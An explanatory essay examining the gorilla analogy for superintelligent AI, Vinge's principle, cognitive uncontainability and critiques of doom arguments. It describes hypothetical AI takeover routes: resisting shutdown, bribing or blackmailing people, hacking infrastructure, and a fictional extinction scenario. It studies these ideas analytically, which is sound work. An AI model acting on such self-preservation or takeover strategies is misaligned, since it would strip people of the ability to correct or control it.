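# Whether advanced AI could do things humans cannot foresee: the comparison with humans and gorillas

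## The comparison with gorillas and the argument built on it

Gorillas are far stronger than people, yet whether any are alive a century from now depends mostly on where people farm, mine and hunt, and how much they spend on conservation. Gorillas have no say in these decisions and, as far as anyone can tell, don't know about them. Some researchers argue by analogy that artificial intelligence (AI) systems much more intelligent than people could put people in the gorillas' position. Some of them also argue that such systems would prevail by means nobody can name in advance, so people should consider catastrophe more likely than a list of known dangers would suggest.

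Such a machine is usually called a superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It is misaligned if it pursues aims that conflict with the wishes of the people affected by it or in charge of it. Catastrophe here means the death of a large share of humanity, or humanity's permanent loss of control over its future. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, instead uses "existential catastrophe", meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and adds a separate premise that permanently losing control to machines would be such a catastrophe.

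### From Turing to the gorillas

The worry predates the comparison with gorillas. In 1951 Alan Turing, a mathematician and founder of much of computer science, told a learned society in Manchester that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) quotes the lecture as an early answer to the question of what happens if AI researchers succeed, which most of them never asked. *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (Russell, 2019) reproduces a passage in which Turing imagined keeping the machines subservient by cutting the power "at strategic moments". He thought that even then people should feel greatly humbled as a species.

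Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), was concerned instead that machines might surprise their programmers. In 1960 he wrote, "As machines learn they may develop unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers." *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) uses this sentence as an epigraph. Wiener's concern does not require the machine to be cleverer than its programmers overall, or to be in charge of anything.

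Five years later I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, described how very large differences in ability could arise. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all intellectual activities could design even better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Good called the first such machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

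The gorilla comparison comes from *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. He begins the preface by saying that other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws, but humans are dominant because they have cleverer brains. Humans now have more influence than gorillas do over what happens to gorillas, and he argues that what happens to humanity would similarly depend on what a machine superintelligence did. He defines superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", a definition Fitch reads back to him in an interview in *Letter from Utopia*.

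Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, named this worry the gorilla problem in the fifth chapter of his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The Next Web's review of the book describes the problem as whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy in a world that includes machines of substantially greater intelligence. In Russell's version, unlike Bostrom's, the apes are partly responsible for what happened to them, because some ten million years ago the gorillas' ancestors accidentally produced the lineage that led to humans. Russell writes, in a passage reprinted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), that the gorillas' "species has essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow".

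The comparison has since become widely used. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, developed it in 2020 into what he called the second species argument, and writers for general readers now use other animals too. Smith (2026), in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, uses his pet rabbit, which had just bitten him. People keep rabbits and not tigers because an owner can restrain a rabbit. Humans have never had to apply that rule to intelligence before, but Smith thinks they will need to within a couple of years, if they don't already.

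### Power and foresight

In their sentences about gorillas, Bostrom and Russell make a point about power, not foresight. Both claim that the less intelligent species lives on the other's terms. People who invoke the gorillas often confuse this with a separate claim, that the less intelligent species also cannot imagine the means used against it. That second claim is closer to Wiener's worry than to Turing's.

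Foresight and power do not always go together. People in a valley that a government plans to flood for a reservoir may know the height of the dam and the date the water will come, but still be powerless to save their homes. Conversely, as Yampolskiy points out, the engineers of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not know which move it would choose on any given turn. Yet no one lost control of anything outside the match.

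Russell's reply to people who would simply switch a dangerous machine off relies on both claims. A superintelligent machine, he writes, "will already have thought of that possibility and taken steps to prevent it". He does not say which steps, and if the claim about foresight is right, nobody could. Not having to specify the steps is a strength of the argument, but it is also a reason for suspicion, because people cannot check a threat that nobody can describe.

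An action can be unforeseen in detail or in kind. Suppose a man parks his car outside his house and expects that thieves might smash a window or force a lock, so he buys an alarm. If somebody smashes the rear window one night, the theft is unforeseen in detail, because he had expected that type of theft but had not predicted the night or the window. Now suppose he has never heard that the key on his hall table gives off a radio signal, and a thief at the front door relays that signal to the car, which unlocks and starts. That theft is unforeseen in kind, because he had not thought of that type of action, and a stronger lock would not have stopped it.

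Two points from the car theft example also apply to AI. First, a type of action can be unforeseen by one person and known to another, as the police knew about relay theft even if the car's owner did not. Second, whether the type was foreseen depends on how broadly it is described. The owner foresaw that someone might steal the car, but not that someone might do it by copying a radio signal through the wall. The useful test is whether the precautions people had taken against the types they knew would also have worked against the new one.

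### The argument in four premises

Put together from these materials, the argument runs as follows.

1. Humans have power over other apes because humans are more intelligent.
2. AI could come to exceed humans in intelligence by a comparable margin.
3. A margin of that size gives the stronger side strategies that the weaker side cannot foresee.
4. The AI's aims conflict with human aims.

Therefore catastrophe is more plausible than the known dangers alone suggest.

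The conclusion is comparative. Premises 1, 2 and 4 are enough to justify worry on their own, as Carlsmith's own case for the danger shows. None of its six premises mentions unforeseen strategies. In 2021 Carlsmith used them to estimate the chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised the estimate to more than 10%. Premise 3 matters to anyone who estimates the danger by listing ways a machine might do great harm and asking how well people could block each one, because the list omits any ways its author failed to think of.

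Premise 1 is less simple than it looks, even in Bostrom's account. He starts from "relatively minor changes in brain size and neurological organization", which let humans think abstractly, communicate complex thoughts and accumulate information over generations, and these gains then compounded. By his figures, human productive capacity in early prehistory took about a million years to grow by enough to keep another million people alive at subsistence level, while the modern world economy grows by that amount every ninety minutes. People before and after the Industrial Revolution had much the same brains, so intelligence in the narrow sense cannot be the whole explanation. Carlsmith, who calls the comparison suggestive "but far from airtight", points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet never controlled the fate of mice.

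Premise 2 refers to a margin, but there is no agreed scale for measuring it. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell answers that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for strings of digits, but that this has done them little good. Carlsmith points out that the quality of a house also has many dimensions, yet a mansion can still be preferable to a shack. The premise can therefore hold without a single scale, but "comparable" can refer only to the consequences of the gap, not to its size.

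Carlsmith, drawing on Bostrom, compares brains with computer hardware to assess whether any such gap is possible. Neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Signals travel at some hundreds of metres a second in the brain and at the speed of light in an optical link. The skull also limits the brain's size. These differences show that there is room above the human level, but not how much power a machine would gain by exceeding it.

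Premise 3 rests on Vinge's principle, named after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. It holds that one cannot predict exactly what a smarter agent will do in a domain, because anyone who could would be as capable in that domain. The principle alone shows only that people may not foresee the agent's actions in detail. The argument requires strategies of a kind people have not foreseen, because a defence built against a known type of attack may work against any version of it. It is much less obvious that a large margin in intelligence reliably produces such strategies.

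Premise 4 gets no help from the gorillas at all. The comparison shows at most what happens to a weaker species once the stronger one wants something incompatible with its welfare, such as its forest. It gives no reason to think that a machine would want any such thing. Gorillas also had no part in deciding what humans would be like, whereas, as Bostrom says directly after his sentence about them, "we get to build the stuff". (He is not reassured. He thinks that controlling a superintelligence looks difficult and that humanity will probably get one attempt, and his book opens with a fable about sparrows who set off to find an owl's egg before working out how to tame an owl.)

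Support for premise 4 has to come from elsewhere. Russell starts with what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds ways to achieve it. People cannot write down everything they care about, so a capable enough machine will pursue an objective that leaves out something important, and it will resist being switched off because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, replies that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless somebody builds one in. Russell answers that nobody needs to, because staying on is a useful step towards almost any goal. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* also treats the matter separately from intelligence. It lists three ingredients for disaster: a system at least as smart as the smartest human in every domain, a goal at odds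 with what almost everyone wants, and resistance to correction or shutdown. Only the first concerns how far ahead the machine is. Someone who rejects premise 4 can accept the other three premises without fearing that a machine will turn on its makers.

### Where people disagree

Few of the people who argue about the gorillas dispute that humans dominate them. They disagree about what follows.

Yampolskiy and others who rely most on premise 3 argue that nobody can predict how a superintelligence would act, and that its safety therefore cannot be guaranteed.

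Sceptics dispute the inference from intelligence to power. In a review excerpted in *Superintelligence 8*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objects to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Brock (2026) complains in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* that the gorilla comparison gives listeners "a picture of helplessness" without identifying which of a machine's capacities would make people helpless.

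Another group thinks the argument does not need methods that humans cannot foresee. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a series of public lectures, argues that AI systems could take over through hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons, all of which anyone can name.

People disagree about premise 1, with some crediting the individual human brain and others crediting culture. Carlsmith notes that a single human without tools or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

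Russell is alarmed about advanced AI, but he is among those who think people could control a machine without predicting its actions. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about what humans want and therefore have a reason to let humans switch them off.

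## The case that a smarter machine's strategies could not be foreseen

Vernor Vinge first met the problem when writing fiction. In the 1960s he published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee made more intelligent by scientists using a computer. He never wrote the sequel he considered important, about the first human to get the same treatment. When he tried something similar, the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it with a letter that Vinge recalls in a passage reprinted in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*: "Sorry—you can’t write this story. Neither can anyone else." A novelist who calls a character a genius still cannot give that character a plan the novelist is unable to think of. In a 1993 paper, which Yampolskiy quotes, Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future".

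Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based an argument about AI on this difficulty. Much of the argument appears on Arbital, an online encyclopedia. He was its main contributor on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people want them to.

### Predicting Deep Blue

Anyone who could predict exactly which move Deep Blue would play in any position could play chess as well as Deep Blue, by playing the moves they predicted. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5 in 1997, according to *Chess and Informatics*. Almost nobody can play that well, so almost nobody can predict its moves. Its programmers could not either, because they had set out to build a machine that played better chess than they did.

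This is Vinge's principle, and Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* attaches two conditions to it. The domain must be too complicated for anyone to play perfectly, and the person predicting must do so without a machine's help. A reader objects below the article that anyone could, in theory, work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper and find its exact move. This is true, but as the reader concedes, it would take an unfeasible amount of time. It would also amount to running Deep Blue very slowly rather than foreseeing its move. The objection shows that the principle concerns what people can work out unaided in the time they have. If they could run a copy of the machine first, they might learn its move without being good at chess.

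### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

If nobody can predict a strong chess player's moves, it is not obvious what it means to believe that the player is strong. Yudkowsky raised this puzzle in *Belief in Intelligence* with the example of Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr G. A weak player guessing either man's next move can only pick the move that looks best to him, so he makes the same guess for both. Yet he surely believes something about Kasparov that he doesn't believe about Mr G.

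Arbital deals with a similar puzzle by imagining a second machine. You are playing Deep Blue, and before each of its moves you write down a probability for every legal move. Even if you are bad at chess, you can avoid overconfidence by giving each of 20 legal moves 5%, because Deep Blue will play exactly one of the 20. But suppose you play reasonably well, and in one position you give 70% to a bishop move, 28% to a rook move and 2% to a pawn move that seems to lose a knight.

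The second machine, RandomBlue, picks each move at random, using the probabilities you assigned to Deep Blue's possible moves. In this position it will play the bishop move 70% of the time, the rook move 28% and the pawn move 2%. Your forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both machines, but you expect Deep Blue to beat you easily and would think you had a good chance against RandomBlue. If every position contains a blunder to which you assign a 2% probability, RandomBlue has about a 55% chance of making at least one in forty moves, and you will be able to exploit it.

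Deep Blue plays the legal move that it estimates gives it the best chance of winning, so, ignoring exact ties, your 2% was your probability that it would rate the pawn move above all the others. If it then plays the pawn move, you learn that it did. That may be partly because the bishop and rook moves were worse than you thought, but a move that looked so bad most likely beat every alternative because it was much better than you thought. You start looking for the trap, and you now expect the rest of the game to go worse for you.

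If RandomBlue plays the same pawn move, you learn only that the lottery landed on it. You take the knight.

Your probabilities for each move are the same for both machines, but the machines choose differently. Deep Blue's choice depends on how good the moves are, while RandomBlue's depends only on how likely you thought each move was. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would know what Deep Blue was going to do, because he could trace every line of play to its end. Everyone else can be unsure of each move and still be fairly sure where the moves lead. Vingean uncertainty means being unsure which actions a smarter agent will take while being confident of their outcome.

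So Yudkowsky does not regard a superintelligence as a complete mystery. Arbital explicitly rejects the idea that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own, and argues that they can know something even without knowing what such a mind ultimately wants. Someone who came across a giant alien machine full of superconducting cables could work out that its builders wanted to move electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. Russell makes the same kind of prediction when he claims that a machine will try to stay switched on whatever its goal.

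The same reasoning applies to anyone who must approve a smarter system before it runs, including an AI that designs its own successor. The designer cannot check the successor's actions one at a time, so it has to rely on general statements that cover any action the successor might take, such as "whichever move it plays, it will have searched for the one most likely to win".

People had ordinary reasons to be confident about the outcome with Deep Blue. Its programmers knew what it was searching for, and anyone could look up its results. That confidence had limits, since Deep Blue won the 1997 match by a single point.

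### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, offers a general proof that does not rely on chess. He tries to show by contradiction that people cannot "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions of a system smarter than they are, even if they know its final goals.

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
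2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. The person is therefore as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The proof refutes the idea that a person could predict every decision. At least some decisions will therefore escape prediction, but the proof does not establish how many, or whether they will matter. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists Yampolskiy's paper under a later title, with the subtitle "On the Impossibility of Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent". The word "All" is important because some of a smarter agent's actions can be predicted. A child who knows the rules of chess can predict a grandmaster's move when the grandmaster is in check and has only one legal move. A physicist's secretary may know exactly which invitations the physicist will turn down without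 understanding any physics.

Yampolskiy does not claim that outcomes and general properties are unpredictable, and he devotes a good part of the paper to people who think they can be predicted. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought that if several superintelligences competed, ordinary economic reasoning would predict some of their behaviour. The physicist Michael Nielsen called it ridiculous to say that nobody could make useful predictions about a world with dominant AI, since the laws of physics rule out at least some possibilities. Yampolskiy himself accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance.

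Another weakness of step 3 is that it treats "smarter" as a single scale. A machine could be better than everyone at physics, programming and military planning, but no better than a veteran diplomat at judging when a negotiation is about to collapse. The diplomat might then predict its decisions in negotiations without being its equal overall, which would not be a contradiction. The usual definition of superintelligence allows such cases because it requires superiority at only *nearly* all cognitive tasks. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI expects weaker AI systems to have "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills in different domains", but expects strong ones to fall well outside the human range. Yampolskiy can avoid the difficulty by reading "smarter than any person" as "better than every person at everything", but then the proof covers only machines with no weak spots. Arbital's version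 is safer because it compares the two minds within one domain.

Yampolskiy also suggests a rule of thumb that a machine will surprise a predictor more as the gap in intelligence between them grows. But surprise alone does not show that something is intelligent, as RandomBlue illustrates. A lottery constantly surprises people and has no intelligence.

He concludes that unpredictability means AI can never be 100% safe, but that people can still aim for safer AI. Few engineers would promise that a bridge is 100% safe either. The proof is sound enough to support his conclusion, but it gives no reason to expect strategies of a kind nobody has thought of.

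### Strategies outside the list

Chess gives no such reason either. Deep Blue's opponent could have listed every legal move available to it, and was unable to foresee only which one it would choose. The argument about catastrophe requires a machine to have options that nobody could list. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when its possible strategies exceed what an observer can imagine, so that the observer cannot say precisely what it can and cannot do.

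Being smarter is the classic way for an AI to become uncontainable, but according to Arbital it is not the only way. An AI that is less competent than a person overall might still find strategies nobody predicted by searching among options that people handle badly. Most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things can be read this way, according to Arbital. If so, a surprise from today's software is poor evidence that it is smarter than its makers.

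Whether an agent is uncontainable also depends on the domain it operates in. In noughts and crosses, a person who knows the basic strategies can play perfectly, so no machine, however intelligent, can do better than draw against them. *Rich domain* defines the opposite case, a rich domain, by two conditions. The space of options must be too large and irregular for people to search it for all the best strategies, and people must not be able to easily use what they know of the domain's workings to set absolute limits on what can happen in it or what someone can achieve.

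Chess clearly meets the first condition but meets the second much less well, since a bishop that starts on a light square can never reach a dark one, no matter how good the player is. *Rich domain* puts the abstract games of noughts and crosses, chess and Go at the bottom of its scale, followed in ascending order by noughts and crosses as played in the real world, the human brain, the internet and the real world as a whole.

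Noughts and crosses ranks above Go when it is played in the real world, because the game then includes a physical opponent and the room around them. Arbital imagines a noughts-and-crosses machine that uses its own transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the other player in the face. The example is silly, but the strategy is unforeseen in kind, because the other player could not have prevented it by placing noughts more carefully.

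Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* adds that even a large domain is rich only if more computing power keeps turning up better solutions. Some problems have one excellent solution and a vast number of others that are all equally bad, with no clues pointing to the good one. Guessing a long random password is an example. A superintelligence limited to guessing would do hardly better than anyone else. To get in, it would need another method, such as asking the owner for the password.

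In the strong form of cognitive uncontainability, the agent uses facts that the observer lacks, so the observer would not recognise a winning strategy even when shown it. Arbital uses the example of someone in the 11th century who wants a cooler house. He would see the point of running cool river water over nearby surfaces. If you showed him a sketch of an air conditioner, without running one or explaining it, he would not recognise it as a solution. *Strong uncontainability*, which sets the example in the 10th century, says he does not know how pressure relates to temperature or how electricity can power a compressor. Even if he thought of the exact design by chance, he would have no reason to build it.

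Strong uncontainability is much more serious than failing to predict a chess move. A player who overlooked a strong move can often see why it is strong once it has been played. If a machine were strongly uncontainable, people could read its full plan before it acted and still not realise what the plan would achieve.

The evidence that a machine would reach this point is mixed and varies by domain. *Strong uncontainability* gives two main arguments that it would. First, some domains are still poorly understood, above all human psychology, where discoveries about how to influence people have often been surprising. Second, people in the 10th century could not have anticipated what people in the 20th would be able to do, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present generation were the first to know all the true laws of nature.

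The two main counterarguments start from existing human knowledge. Chemists know enough to say that nobody, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents. The second argument uses the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of other civilisations in such a large and old universe. The absence of visitors would be even harder to explain if faster-than-light travel were possible, so the paradox is weak evidence that not even a superintelligence could achieve it.

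Physicists can turn lead into gold, in minute quantities, with a particle accelerator, so the chemistry example is less reassuring than it looks. The limit applies only to someone who uses nothing but chemical reagents, just as the draw is guaranteed only if play stays within the grid.

The historical argument has a difficulty too. Human brains were much the same in the 10th century as in the 20th. People who make the argument think this strengthens it, because if equal minds can differ so much in what they can do, unequal ones could differ even more. But it also suggests that the centuries differed because of knowledge, which large numbers of people collected by experiment over a very long time. A machine would become strongly uncontainable once it knew important facts that people did not, and intelligence alone does not supply those facts. Neither the air conditioner example nor Vinge's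 principle shows how quickly a machine could acquire them.

Arbital connects the two ideas in one sentence, claiming that superhuman performance in a rich domain "strongly implies cognitive uncontainability because of Vinge’s Principle". This is the weakest step in the argument, because the principle by itself guarantees only surprises in the details.

A general who is far more skilled than his opponent may still win with an encirclement that both studied at staff college. In a rich domain, more types of action remain undiscovered, so a new one is more likely, but how much more likely depends on the domain.

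### The argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, brought the argument to general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect everyone to die if somebody builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*), a condition the book's title omits.

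The book's sixth chapter, "We'd Lose", is about how a conflict between people and such a machine would end. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the AI could begin with ordinary methods, such as paying people to do things for it or stealing their secrets to blackmail them, and later hack critical infrastructure or take over robots. The book cites Truth_Terminal, a language model with an account on X, which asked for money to hire a server and ended up with more than $50 million in cryptocurrency from its audience. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even an AI about as clever as a "moderately genius human" would beat humanity, because it could copy itself almost instantly, think much faster than people and work without breaks.

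Beyond that point they decline to say how the AI would win. They compare it to Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than Deep Blue. Anyone can be sure that Stockfish will beat a human player without knowing any of its moves in advance. They claim the same confidence that a superintelligence would win, though they do not expect to be able to name its strategies or technologies. They call the details of the future "hard calls" and its overall direction an "easy call".

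The book nevertheless contains a detailed story in which an AI called Sable causes human extinction. *Resources for Part II*, a page on the book's website, states that the story "isn’t a prediction". Each detail may be plausible, but the chance that all of them are right falls quickly as details are added. Ten independent details that are each 80% likely have only about an 11% chance of all being true.

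In *Why did you pick this setup?*, another page on the site, Yudkowsky and Soares add that a realistic story would be harder to believe. To describe social media or obesity to someone in 1925, when most people had never listened to the radio or seen a refrigerator, you would first have to change their whole picture of the world. So they chose a story set close to the present, which they call "more plausible, and thus less realistic". They also made Sable's expansion especially slow and easy to follow.

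Finding a hole in Sable's plan does not refute the book, just as preparing for one opening does not teach a player to beat Stockfish. But the story is not evidence for the book's conclusion either, because an easy call, as Yudkowsky and Soares define it, requires almost all paths to end in the same place, and the story shows only one path. They say that ten or a hundred stories would be more convincing, but that they had no room for them. They invite unpersuaded readers to write a detailed story in which things go well, and predict that it will depend on an AI that is unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. By their own account, the case has to rest on the arguments in the first part of the book.

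The comparison with Stockfish needs further support to make this case. People know Stockfish's goal, they have seen it win many games, and the rules of chess guarantee that its opponent loses when it wins. There is no such record for a superintelligence, and it would take a separate argument to show that its goals would conflict with people's.

The confidence that Yudkowsky and Soares express is also in some tension with the idea of uncontainability. If people cannot say precisely what a machine can and cannot do, they cannot rule out that it would defeat humanity, but it does not follow that it would. That conclusion also requires that the machine's advantage be large and that such an advantage help it win in the real world, as it would in chess.

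Several reviewers thought the book argued too little for some of its premises. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* is by a reviewer who has debated Yudkowsky for years and agrees with about half of what he and Soares say. The reviewer accepts that they argue at length for their explicit premises, including the first, that a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to, but objects that they barely argue for two further premises that are equally important, and that the book proves "a fair bit less than what it states". Collier, in *More Was Possible*, similarly complains that Yudkowsky and Soares do not fully explain some of their premises.

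Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) went further in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They had expected a book with such a title to be full of evidence, and reported that it was not. With their own title, they also charge that nothing could count against the story. They were answering critics who say their work on AI will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the matter, but that does not affect whether the book lacks evidence.

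Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* is the reply that deals most directly with unforeseen means, and it denies that the outcome is easy to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting the world and steering it. The review objects that this definition assumes its conclusion, because an economist can understand a market without directing it. It then argues that the world would be hard to steer. An AI would have to experiment to learn what it needed, and markets, governments and ecosystems would react as it did so. Some of these systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no shortcut to finding out what they will do, even for a more intelligent machine.

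Yampolskiy uses the same idea for the opposite purpose, to argue that people cannot predict complex programs without running them. He also cites a result by Israeli and Goldenfeld that limits both arguments. They studied cellular automata, simple grids of cells that change according to fixed rules, and found that some irreducible ones become predictable when one ignores the fine detail and follows only the large-scale pattern. A machine might therefore be able to steer a society roughly without predicting it exactly, and people might likewise be able to predict the machine roughly. To defeat people, the machine would only need better foresight than theirs in the matters that decided the contest. The review's objection is strongest where events are so chaotic that hardly anyone could foresee them better, and there a superintelligence would have little more advantage than it has in noughts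 and crosses.

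## The case that greater intelligence would gain less than the comparison suggests

David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford and a founder of quantum computing, denies that any machine could leave people in the position of a gorilla, which could never understand what a logging concession is, however patiently someone explained it. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues for universality, the claim that a human mind, given time and tools, can understand anything that any mind can understand. People crossed a threshold that other apes did not, and he thinks there is no higher one for a machine to cross.

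### Understanding eventually and understanding in time

Deutsch reasons partly from computers. In 1936 Turing described a machine that could, with the right program, carry out any computation that any other computer could. A laptop can therefore run whatever a supercomputer runs, given enough memory and time. Deutsch thinks explanation works in much the same way. If a machine grasps something that people do not, and people lack only speed or memory, they can make up the shortfall with computers, notebooks and one another's help. The alternative is that people lack something no tool could supply, so part of the world will always be beyond human explanation. Deutsch sees no real difference between believing that and believing in the supernatural.

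That last step is open to doubt, because dogs will never understand calculus even though there is nothing supernatural about it. Deutsch would answer that the only threshold is the ability to explain things, which people have and dogs lack entirely. He may be right, but nobody has yet met a mind that could test the claim.

Even if he is right, the argument about unforeseen strategies is weakened less than it seems, because people can fail to foresee a strategy they are capable of understanding. The German officers who relied on the Enigma cipher machine in the Second World War had minds as universal as those of the people at Bletchley Park who were reading their messages, and they could have understood the British methods. Yet several times they suspected a leak, investigated, decided that the cipher was sound, and kept using it.

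Sometimes understanding would also take far too long to be practical. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million chess positions a second. A person checking one position a second, without sleeping, would need more than six years to cover one second of its search. If a machine thought a thousand times faster than people, it could do a year of human planning in under nine hours.

Universality is a stronger argument against strong uncontainability, the idea that people would not recognise a machine's winning plan even if they saw it. The man in the 11th century who could not understand a sketch of an air conditioner could have learned about pressure and electricity from a good teacher. Similarly, people who had a machine's plan, an honest explanation of it and enough time to study them could work out what the plan would do, whereas a gorilla could not. But people might not get the explanation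 or the time.

### Clever people and uncooperative animals

Maciej Ceglowski, a programmer and essayist, answered Bostrom's book with a 2016 talk in Zagreb, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He doubts that greater intelligence helps much with a creature that does not want to cooperate. He asked his audience to imagine Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Even if Hawking had spent his whole career studying what motivates cats, Ceglowski argued, he still could not have persuaded the cat to get in.

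Ceglowski anticipated the complaint that he had picked a man who could not move. He argued that a new AI would be in much the same state, because it would be running on a server and would have to persuade people to act for it. Einstein, whom Ceglowski described as burly, could have tried to force the cat in, but force has nothing to do with intelligence, and the cat would have put up a good fight. Even large groups with modern weapons can fail. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns set out to kill the emus that were troubling farmers, but the emus scattered and disappeared into the landscape.

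All three examples stop too early. A cat owner who can't force the cat into a carrier can leave food in it for a week, or get a sedative from the vet. People also decide where the cat lives and whether it breeds, and the cat has no comparable say over them. The emus did beat the army's machine guns, but the authorities later switched to a better plan, paying a bounty for each dead bird, and hunters claimed about 57,000 in six months of 1934.

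The examples do show that a clever agent may need time, several attempts and the means to carry them out. The Australian authorities had the money to pay people who had rifles. An AI on a server would have to get such resources from people, so a lot would depend on how persuasive it was. Ceglowski suspected that a very large gap in intelligence might even make persuasion harder, because a machine might be no more able to think like a human than a human is to think like a cat. But companies have since trained language models on enormous quantities of human writing, which gives the models far more information about how people think than Hawking had about his cat.

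Brock objects to how people who use the gorilla comparison treat the word "intelligence". He thinks they move from "better at a task" to "generally smarter", and then to "able to pursue a future of its own choosing", without giving evidence for either step. He gives two definitions to show how much depends on the choice. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, while Bostrom uses the word roughly for skill at finding means to an end. A program that had practised on every past exam paper might score very well on the next one and still be slow to learn anything unfamiliar. Brock points out that neither definition implies that a system has interests of its own.

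An essay in the magazine *Persuasion* goes further and treats intelligence as a subjective judgement, like beauty or virtue. Lawyers do not answer bar exam questions in their daily work, so a machine that passes the exam may still be unfit to practise law.

People who accept all of this can still make the argument about catastrophe without using the word "intelligence". The argument needs only an agent that is much better than people at planning how to achieve its goals and at inventing the tools to do so. That is close to Bostrom's definition. The argument does not require a single scale for ranking minds, or a machine that experiences anything, since a chess program can win without feeling any desire to win.

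But someone who drops the word and claims only an advantage in planning and invention then has to show that machines have that advantage in the matters that would decide a conflict. Brock complained that this evidence was missing. No general definition can provide it, but tests of particular abilities can provide some of it.

### Errors that multiply

In response to Yudkowsky and Soares, *Reason*'s reviewer objected that markets and governments are too unruly for anyone to steer by prediction. Heninger and Johnson (2023) make this point more precisely in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*. They imagine a mind with unlimited intelligence, memory and computing power that must still obey the laws of physics. Such a mind could gain little at noughts and crosses, and it could also gain little at tasks too hard for any mind to do well. They argue that predicting a chaotic system is often one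 of those tasks.

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Pinball is one of Heninger's examples, and a simplified version shows how quickly the errors grow. In this version, a ball bounces between round posts, travelling 10 centimetres from one to the next, and the radii of the ball and a post add up to 5 centimetres. If the ball arrives slightly to the left of where you expected, it strikes the curved post at a slightly different angle, and the direction in which it leaves is wrong by twice that difference.

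If the ball's position is wrong by d when it hits a post nearly head-on, its direction after the bounce will be wrong by an angle of about 2d/R, where R is the combined radius. When it reaches the next post, a distance L away, its position will be wrong by d + 2Ld/R, which is 5d with these measurements. Each bounce therefore makes the error about five times larger, and slightly more once the errors in direction start to add up.

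Suppose you begin with an error the width of an atom, about a ten-billionth of a metre. After 12 bounces it has grown to more than two centimetres, nearly the width of the ball. After 13 it is about 12 centimetres, and you can no longer say whether the ball will hit the next post. Measuring a thousand times more finely would let you predict only about four more bounces. Heninger and Johnson add that quantum mechanics rules out perfect precision, so no amount of intelligence would remove the error altogether.

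The weather behaves in a similar way. According to Heninger and Johnson, simulations of the atmosphere have become better at short forecasts, but after about ten days they are less accurate than the historical averages for the same place. The improvement over the years looks roughly linear, and they guess that this is because forecasters have used exponentially more computing power on a problem that gets exponentially harder.

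They think chaos in the brain probably also makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for a machine to gain precise, long-term control over a person. They admit that nobody knows how much of the brain's activity is chaotic, though single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically.

As with Israeli and Goldenfeld's cellular automata, the large-scale pattern may still be predictable. The owner of an arcade can't predict where any ball will go, but may have a good idea of how much money the pinball machine earns in a week. In some chaotic systems, however, the averages also drift unpredictably.

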